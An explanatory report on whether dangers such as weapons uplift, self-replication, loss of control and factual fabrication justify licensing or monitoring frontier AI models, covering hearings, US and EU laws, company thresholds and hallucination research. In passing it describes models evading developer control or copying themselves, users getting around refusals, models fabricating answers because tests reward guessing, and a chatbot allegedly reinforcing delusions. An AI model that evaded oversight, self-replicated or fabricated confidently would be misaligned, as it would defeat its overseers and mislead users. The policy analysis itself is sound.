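# Whether weapons uplift, self-replication and other specific AI risks justify licensing or monitoring frontier models

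## The question, the risks named and the kinds of oversight

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its day, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Laws often define the category by the computing power used in training, because officials can ask for that figure before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have named particular dangers as reasons to oversee these models: false statements that a model presents as fact, help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and models that copy themselves or escape their developers' control. People disagree about how real each danger is and what governments should do about it.

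The sharpest disagreement is over whether to require prior permission. Licensing forbids an activity, such as training, releasing or exporting a model, until a public authority permits it. Monitoring is continuing oversight in which a developer registers its models, discloses information about them, tests them, opens them to auditors and reports incidents, but does not need prior approval.

Much existing law regulates what people do with a tool, without licensing or monitoring the tool itself. A company that discriminates when it grants credit is responsible whether a person or a program made the decision. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, made that point to US senators on 16 May 2023, at a hearing whose transcript appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). She urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology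 itself. Senator Mazie Hirono saw a difficulty, because the same tool that writes a joke on request can write material for an election fraud, and a rule about uses has to tell them apart. A medical regulator can judge a program that reads X-rays by its one use, but a frontier model has as many uses as its users can think of, and most of them arise after its developer has finished it.

### From lawsuits to licences

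Oversight comes in degrees, and laws usually combine several of them. The forms below run roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Form of oversight | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Liability after harm | An injured person sues the developer or the user, and a court decides who pays. No official looks at the model beforehand. |
| Registration | The developer tells a public authority that the model exists and who is responsible for it. |
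| Disclosure | The developer publishes its test results, known weaknesses and safety plans, or hands them to the authority. |
| Incident reporting | The developer reports failures and serious misuse. The authority collects the reports and warns others. |
| Testing | The developer or a government laboratory runs set tests for dangerous abilities. |
| Outside audit | Independent experts with access to the model check the developer's tests and claims. |
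| Power to stop a model | The authority orders the developer to suspend, change or withdraw a model that it finds unsafe. |
| Prior licence | The developer applies, shows that it meets the standards and waits. The authority grants or refuses the licence, and can later revoke it. |

Requiring a licence before release and having the power to stop a model can rest on the same safety standards, but they have different effects while officials are deciding. A slow agency keeps harmless models off the market if it must license them first, and leaves dangerous ones in use if it can only issue stop orders.

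Liability is a light form of oversight because nobody intervenes in advance, though a large enough claim may still be a heavy burden on a company. Senator Josh Hawley preferred it to a new agency. He said in the Senate Judiciary Committee's May transcript that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that Congress should therefore give people harmed by AI a clear right to sue. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Liability is also less useful for very large harms. A court can compensate a patient who followed bad medical advice from a chatbot, but it can offer little after an epidemic, when the damage may exceed everything the defendant owns.

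Licensing has practical problems of its own. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. Stanford HAI's brief on the study, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that a licensing regime would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria, which could take years to set up. It adds that licensing might burden small developers and safety researchers while giving the richest companies more market power. According to the brief, many of these worries also apply to the other three tools, so they are not enough by themselves to justify choosing monitoring over licensing. Governments have since tried both disclosure and licensing. California's frontier AI law relies on disclosure, and in June 2026 the US government imposed a licence requirement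 on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

### How the risks entered the debate

The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing of May 2023 took place six months after the release of ChatGPT, and the senators spent most of it on harms they could already see. Hallucination, or factual fabrication, comes up repeatedly in the transcript. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, worried about chatbots that answer questions on drug interactions. Amy Klobuchar and her staff had asked ChatGPT to draft a tweet telling voters where to go when a Minnesota polling place had long lines, and it gave an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Marcus described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Chris Coons said such systems deliver wildly wrong information in an authoritative tone.

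Most of the remedies proposed for this were modest. Blumenthal suggested that independent laboratories publish accuracy scorecards similar to nutrition labels, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed. Marcus went further. He wanted a safety review before any release to a mass public, like those of the US Food and Drug Administration, and a monitoring agency that could recall products after release.

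Altman called for licensing on other grounds. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three concrete rules, Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests, and independent auditors would check the results. His example of a test was whether a model can replicate itself and get out "into the wild". Self-replication here means that a model copies its own weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and software to other machines and runs there without human help. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what threshold should trigger the licence requirement, Altman said that computing power would be the easiest measure but that he would prefer one based on ability. He improvised two examples, a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and one that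 can help create novel biological agents.

Altman did not think the models of the day had crossed such a line. He told Hirono that those models did not need a licensing agency, and that the scheme was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. His case for licensing therefore rested on abilities he expected future models to have. When a leading company asks for rules, it invites the suspicion that heavy burdens will keep small competitors out. Altman raised this danger himself when Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of an agency, and said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in front. Marcus agreed and also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency only appears to act while its burdens shut out small companies.

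The emphasis had shifted by the hearing of 25 July 2023, ten weeks later. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's second volume under that title, records testimony on biological weapons by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Anthropic had spent six months studying the subject with biosecurity specialists. Amodei said that some steps in producing such a weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that this scarcity helps protect the public. He said the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating, he saw a substantial risk that AI tools would fill in all of them within two to three years.

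This was thin evidence. In his spoken testimony, Amodei gave no success rates and no comparison with people working without AI, and he described his forecast as an extrapolation. The forecast can be checked, though, because it was for roughly 2025 to 2026. He asked for tests that new models must pass before release, some of them run by outsiders and by government security experts, and for a way to recall a model when the tests turn out to have been wrong. He conceded that the science of testing was in its infancy and that without good measurement the whole apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

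The other two witnesses at that hearing, both senior AI researchers, went further on loss of control, where a model acts outside its developer's or user's direction and they cannot readily stop it. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal wanted licences for the people and organisations that build powerful systems. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a compulsory kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or replicates itself, and forced recall for systems that break the rules. He argued that companies would have a strong reason to find out how their products work if a recall lasted until they proved the fault would never recur. Blumenthal pointed out that aviation has a system for reporting accidents and incidents, while AI companies had no duty to report anything. All three witnesses supported such a duty.

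A recall works only if somebody still controls the model. Developers rely on safeguards, such as refusals, filters on requests and checks on who has access, to stop people from misusing a model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run it, alter it and try to remove the safeguards. Amodei told the senators that a company that keeps control of its model can watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a user, but can do none of these things after an uncontrolled release. He considered the risks of the open models then available fairly limited, but the trend towards larger ones worried him.

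### The 2023 argument for treating frontier models separately

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) turned these concerns into a structured case. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies with a direct stake in any regulation. Not all of them endorsed every claim. They defined frontier models more narrowly than most people do, as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. As a first approximation, they suggested looking at models trained with a very large amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was perhaps more than any model had used by then. They accepted that rules for particular sectors are useful but argued that such rules leave a gap, for three reasons.

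Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Persian, have seemed to jump suddenly from one model size to the next. Other researchers have disputed this reading of the data. Abilities also grow after release, as users find better ways to phrase requests, companies train the model further on specialist material, and people connect it to a search engine or calculator. A test on the day of release measures only the abilities that testers have managed to draw out by then.

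Misuse is also hard to prevent. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but determined users keep finding ways around the refusals. Misuse is often impossible to recognize from the model's output alone. A model uses the same skill to draft a company's internal newsletter and to draft propaganda, and the difference depends on circumstances that the developer cannot see.

Another risk is that the models themselves spread. In 2023 an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars to train but very little to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Competitors also catch up. A group of researchers reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, and published their version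 about two years after the original announcement. Thieves may also steal a model before its release.

The argument depends on all three parts. If tests reliably found every dangerous ability, a check before release would be enough. If models stayed under their developers' control, an authority could withdraw a dangerous one later. The combination led Anderljung and colleagues to want oversight during development as well as afterwards.

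Even so, they put licensing last among their options, after voluntary standards, compulsory disclosure, and an authority with powers to investigate and fine. They reserved it for "the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and lighter methods look inadequate, and they thought that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might be excessive. A licence could apply only to deployment, as with new medicines, or also to development, as with the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States. Licensing development would cover theft before release and risky use inside the company. Like critics of regulation, they warned that it might slow safety research along with everything else, strengthen established companies, and fail if officials know much less than the firms they supervise.

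In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities dangerous enough to meet their definition, so they based their argument on what the next generations might do. Several generations have been released since, and the case for oversight now depends much more on what people have measured in them.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other available resources, such as the internet. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible.

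Suppose ten amateurs try to repair a dishwasher with manuals and online videos, and five succeed. Ten similar amateurs also have a chatbot, and seven succeed. The uplift is two repairs in ten, because about five would have succeeded without the chatbot. If some attempts flood the kitchen, the marginal risk is the extra flooding that comes with the chatbot, beyond what amateurs with manuals already cause. This risk can be large even when the uplift is small, if easy advice leads many more people to attempt repairs. It can also be close to zero despite a large uplift, if every kitchen has a valve that shuts off the water in time.

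Anderljung and colleagues use this comparison in their standard for danger. An ability should count as dangerous, they argue, only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above the risk from what people could do without it. Amodei's remark about knowledge missing from Google and textbooks follows the same logic, since a model that repeats a textbook adds little. The baseline is hard to choose, because once a developer publishes an open-weight model, it becomes one of the existing tools, and the next model may add only slightly to what people can already do. A series of small additions could then amount to a large one without any single release looking alarming.

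Judging whether a particular danger justifies oversight starts with stating the risk precisely enough that a test could provide evidence against it. The next steps are to examine the evidence that models add to the risk and to estimate how much harm would follow. Choosing a form of oversight makes sense only after that, along with checking whether it would reduce the harm.

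## First step: state the risk so that it can be tested

The claim that "AI could help make weapons" is true of almost any AI model. No experiment could show it to be false, so officials can't use it to decide which models need oversight. A testable version has to specify who gets the help, what task they attempt, what they would use without the model, how much harm is at stake and what part the model plays in causing it.

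Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) made these choices in a study at Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. They began with the actor, since a model that helps a biology student may be useless to a virologist. For the biological part, they wanted people who had completed at least one college course in microbiology or a related life science but had no degree in the field. The task was to write an attack plan, from finding materials to using the weapon. People without the model had an ordinary internet search engine. Every scenario aimed at 100 casualties or more.

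The model's contribution is harder to measure, because someone who writes a good plan with a model might have written it anyway. The team therefore compared people who had the model from the start with people who never had it. Another group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. Any improvement in the revised plans can't be clearly credited to the model, because people may improve a plan simply by returning to it, and no group revised without the model.

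With those choices made, the opening sentence becomes roughly this: "People who have passed a college biology course but hold no biology degree will write better plans for a biological attack with at least 100 casualties if they have model X than if they have only a search engine, and the difference in experts' blind ratings will be statistically significant." This claim could turn out to be false, and it is much narrower than the original because it covers one model, one group of people and a written plan that somebody would still have to carry out.

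The wording of a risk can determine whether the evidence supports it. Gupta and colleagues found that, by one measure, the model's instructions reached expert level across the weapon types, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. Claiming that a model can instruct like an expert is different from claiming that it adds to what people can already do, and American legislators have used versions of both claims.

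### The FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Its other sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Much of the bill depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which it defines in a single long sentence (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

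The sentence begins with "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will "materially contribute" to a large harm. The definition can apply before anyone has died, but it gives no probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-a-million chance may both be foreseeable, and the reader has to judge which of them is material. (A separate clause weighs a model's benefits against its risks.) The model need not be the only cause of the harm, but the bill doesn't specify how large its contribution must be.

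The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, and none of the bill's 22 definitions specifies how severe an injury must be. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in share value does not. Without that exception, bad news that cut an AI company's market value by more than $1 billion could count as a catastrophe. The figure of 50 is a political choice. California's SB 53 also uses it, but an earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

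All this harm has to arise from "a single incident", which the bill also leaves undefined. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to 60 people in different cities over a year, that is most naturally 60 incidents, and none of them qualifies. It is less clear whether a malicious program that spreads through a thousand companies in a week counts as one incident or many.

The model must also do one of three things in the incident, one of which is to provide assistance "that is not publicly available" in the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The bill includes the comparison missing from the vague sentence, but it doesn't specify who receives the help. Help for a beginner and help for a government's weapons scientists both count, if enough harm could follow.

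Another is to act "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention" in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The comparison with a person avoids the question of whether software can commit a crime, but it leaves open how to treat intent, which most of these crimes require. An attack that a criminal closely directs falls outside this clause, although the weapons clause may still apply if the model helped build a "cyber weapon", another term the bill does not define.

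The last is "evading control" by the developer or a user. The bill does not mention self-replication, so a model that copied itself to other machines would qualify only if the copying amounted to evasion and created a foreseeable risk of harm on the required scale. Elsewhere the bill lists any loss of control as a "critical safety incident", even if nobody is hurt. The equivalent clauses in California and New York require a death or bodily injury.

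### What counts as already public

The bill then excludes three things from the definition. The first is lawful activity of the federal government, an exclusion that depends on who is acting, regardless of how dangerous the model is. The second is harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model did not materially contribute, which mostly repeats the opening requirement. The third, which matters most for the debate about uplift, is the risk from information that people can already get, in much the same form, "from a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model).

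This writes marginal risk into the law. The quoted words also stop the baseline from rising with every open-weight release, because a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a rival's freely downloadable one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) leaves out this qualification and describes the exclusion simply as covering publicly accessible information.

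The weapons clause has no such qualification, which looks like a drafting gap. A developer could argue that the clause never covered help that anyone can get from a free open-weight model, because that help is "publicly available". The exclusion would then not matter. A regulator or a court would have to decide which reading applies.

The word "information" is also a problem. Much of what a beginner needs is help choosing among facts, putting them in order and finding out why an attempt failed. The facts may all be online, scattered over fifty pages, while a model fits them to one person's problem. A tester can check whether a fact is public, but two honest testers could disagree about whether a tailored explanation is "substantially similar" to those fifty pages.

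### California, New York and the European Union

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the federal bill borrowed much of its definition, as the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definition and the same exclusions as SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

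The weapons clauses in both state laws differ from the one in the FRONTIER Act. They require "expert-level assistance" without mentioning public availability, and leave comparison with existing sources to the exclusion. This avoids the drafting gap, but makes the clauses depend more on how good the help is than on how much it adds. They also omit cyber weapons. If a hacker used a model to write an attack program, directed the attack personally and did $2 billion of damage, the federal definition might cover it, but neither state's seems to, because a person was in charge throughout.

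The European Union's AI Act instead defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and could spread widely. That impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) lists four specific risks that every signatory must assess. Signing is voluntary, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed.

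| | FRONTIER Act (bill) | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The same | No figure |
| Help with weapons | Assistance that is not publicly available | Expert-level assistance | Much lower barriers for attackers, or much greater impact |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks without meaningful human oversight, and help with cyber weapons | Attacks without meaningful human oversight | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
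| Loss of control | Evading the developer or user | The same | People cannot reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
| Manipulation | Not included | Not included | One of the four specified risks |
| Factual fabrication | Not included | Not included | A possible source of risk, but not a specified one |

The Code defines harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. It is the least testable of the four specified risks because persuasion is ordinary in politics and advertising, and a tester would have to say where it becomes distortion. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* used manipulation as an example of ambiguity that leaves much to the provider's judgement. The second draft also listed large-scale illegal discrimination, which is not a specified risk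 in the final Code.

None of the three American definitions includes factual fabrication, although it took up much of the Senate hearing in May 2023. A false answer about a medicine would fall outside them even if it killed more than 50 people at once, because it is not help with a weapon, a crime on the list or an escape from control. The Code lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the traits that can give rise to systemic risks, and false content among the examples that companies should consider when they look for risks beyond the specified four. A company could then conclude that fabrication by its model is a systemic risk, but the Code does not classify it as one in advance.

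### Thresholds that companies set

A company cannot run a test for "more than 50 deaths". The American laws and the federal bill therefore require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The companies choose these thresholds themselves, though under the FRONTIER Act a federal official would set minimum requirements for the plans that contain them. The EU Code calls for measurable tiers based on ability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

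Companies agree most closely on biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. Most contain some version of the same question: does the model significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have?

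Developers differ on the details. Anthropic's threshold concerned people with a basic scientific or technical background, who have money and up to a year but no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic compared them with people using the online resources of 2023. OpenAI used the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Amazon compared its models with other public research and tools, without naming a year, and asked whether a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Fixing a year keeps the baseline from changing as AI tools improve. The American exclusion does the same by ignoring other foundation models. But a fixed year becomes less realistic over time, because by 2026 nobody planning an attack is limited to the internet of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum treats the right baseline as an open question.

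Company thresholds measure ability because a developer can test ability before release, whereas harm appears only afterwards. They therefore leave out much of what determines harm. Two models with identical test scores pose different dangers if one refuses dangerous requests and its developer can cut off users, while anyone can download and alter the other. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and whether they can get the laboratories and materials they would need. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that information alone may not overcome these practical obstacles. It recommends using the non-expert threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards. For a licensing system, crossing the threshold is a good reason to investigate a model further but, taken alone, a weaker reason to forbid it.

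A threshold based on ability can also miss harms that need no special ability. For example, a model that gives slightly wrong medical advice to a hundred million people may show no dangerous skills in testing.

Critics' more basic complaint is that many thresholds are too vague to test. OpenAI, for example, promises to act when a model gives novices "meaningful" help towards biological or chemical threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, objects that it is unclear whether this means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The difference is very large, since a population may contain millions of people with some technical training. The Frontier Model Forum accepts the general point. Every company qualifies uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and none of these words has an agreed definition.

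*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. The scores involve judgement, and they measure written commitments, so a careful company that published little detail would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a company that matched the best existing policy on each criterion would score 54%, so immature science is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

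Companies can also change what they track. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The first version of the policy set thresholds for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped it in 2025 because it did not fit the new criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found that reasoning unconvincing and argued that OpenAI still has its own responsibility even if society also needs to respond. OpenAI's main safety policy therefore leaves out a danger that the EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, requires it to assess.

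Some revisions are improvements. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the danger of concern more closely (Anthropic 2026). It had rewritten its whole policy three months earlier, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of its former unilateral commitments became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic kept certain protections at its chemical and biological thresholds regardless of what its competitors do. Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from a retreat unless companies explain their changes. California now requires companies to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, as New York will from January 2027. Stelling and colleagues also worry about companies measuring risk relative to their competitors. If each company asks only whether its model is more dangerous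 than those its rivals already offer, standards can fall across the industry even if every company keeps its commitments.

Even a precise threshold needs a rule for unclear results. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that a model had reached its highest cyber threshold, called Critical, after placing earlier models one level below. Under that standard, the company acts unless tests show that the ability is absent. If it instead required proof that the ability is present, the same tests could lead to the opposite decision.

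## Testing the case from factual fabrication

Factual fabrication has the longest public record of the dangers named as grounds for oversight. Anyone can ask a chatbot a question and check the answer, and since 2023 judges have been writing decisions about case law that chatbots invented.

### Why models guess

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts it to give more useful answers and score better on tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traced fabrication to both stages. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

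"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have no pattern from which it could work out a date that appeared once or never in its training data.

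Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks. One is producing true statements, and the other is sorting a mixture of true and false statements into the right piles. A language model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so anyone can turn it into a sorter by accepting the statements above some cutoff. If the sorter makes many mistakes, the model must be giving a good deal of probability to falsehoods, and it will sometimes produce them. In rough form:

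error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − two corrections

One correction is small when false answers far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, where 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for any given person. The other is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration.

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the mathematics gives a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appeared at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see new ones.

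A finished product can still avoid fabrication. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never fabricates. Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. Two models both know 60 of the answers, and on the other 40 each has a best guess with a one-in-four chance of being right. One model always guesses, so it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The other admits ignorance 40 times and gets 60 right and none wrong. Their scores depend on what a wrong answer costs:

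| Points lost for each wrong answer | Model that always guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

With no penalty, the model that made 30 false statements wins. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose announcing a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions to each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. A target of 75% means a penalty of three points. (The paper prints two, but its own formula gives three.)

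OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows the same pattern in two real models tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, 75% wrongly and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, 26% wrongly and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model ahead, although it made almost three times as many false statements. Adding one point per correct answer and deducting one per error would give the older model −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

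Test designers have begun to reward models for not hallucinating. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, now gives 5% of the weight in its main index to not hallucinating and another 10% to accuracy on the same questions. This is a weaker incentive than Kalai and colleagues wanted, since they asked for penalties within the mainstream tests themselves. Their theory also counts all errors equally, whether a wrong birthday or a wrong drug dose. They acknowledge this limitation, which matters for regulation.

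### How often current models fabricate

That part of the index uses a test called AA-Omniscience, whose original version had 6,000 questions on 42 economically relevant topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gave a false answer instead of admitting ignorance.

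In June 2026 the rates varied widely between models. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post on arrowtsx.dev that drew on the test's public results, listed 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Fable 5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis. If the two Fable 5 figures come from the same set of results, it gave false answers to about 17 questions in every 100, which is 48% of the 35 it did not answer correctly.

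By November at least one model was doing far better. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported a 4.2% rate for a Google model not yet released, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. That is at most two or three false answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis had revised the questions in October, removing those that had become too easy, so the June and November rates are not strictly comparable. The rates also don't describe everyday use, where people ask many easier questions.

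Tools that search a database before answering help, but they still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools of this kind hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing useful.

### Invented cases in court

An early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the judge asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, largely for how the lawyers acted after the citations were questioned.

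The case is an early entry in Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists decisions worldwide where a court found or implied that a party had relied on fabricated material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. The quarterly numbers fell during the year, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools. The latest numbers may still rise as he finds more decisions.

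Most of those responsible had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Of the lawyers' entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction. Where a court ordered payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest sum was $110,204, a mixture of penalties and legal fees. These figures cover only cases that courts noticed and wrote about. Nobody knows how many fabrications passed unchallenged or how many people used AI without trouble, so the database can't show how often AI use leads to fabrications in filings.

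The stakes are sometimes much higher than the penalties. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's search of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI tool had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

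Charlotin himself doesn't regard hallucination as a major problem for the courts. Fake citations are unusually easy to catch because the opposing side has every reason to look them up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones. The service won't catch a real case cited for a point it doesn't support, or a brief that makes a concession the client didn't need to make. These errors look like ordinary legal writing, and a drop in fake citations doesn't show that they are becoming less common too.

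### Defamation and consumer protection

As well as wasting courts' time with invented cases, a model can harm people who never used it by falsely accusing them of crimes. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody in it had accused him of anything. He sued OpenAI for defamation.

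Walters lost in May 2025. The Georgia judge gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own (Haynes Boone, *Defamation in the AI Age*). One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). This finding rested on OpenAI's warnings to users about inaccurate answers and Riehl's admission that he had not believed this one (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, 2025).

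The judge also rejected the idea that a developer is automatically liable for every hallucination. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman reads the opinion as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with "actual malice". American law requires public figures to prove that the defendant acted with actual malice, which means knowing a statement was false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. On this reading, public figures would rarely win.

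*Walters* was an easy case for OpenAI, though, because the only person who read the falsehood recognised it as false and never published it. A private citizen who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's false statement would have a stronger claim, and a ruling by one state trial court does not settle how that case would end.

Eight state attorneys general took another route on 14 October 2026, when they sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. According to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the claims rest on state consumer protection laws.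 OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it wants rules for the whole industry.

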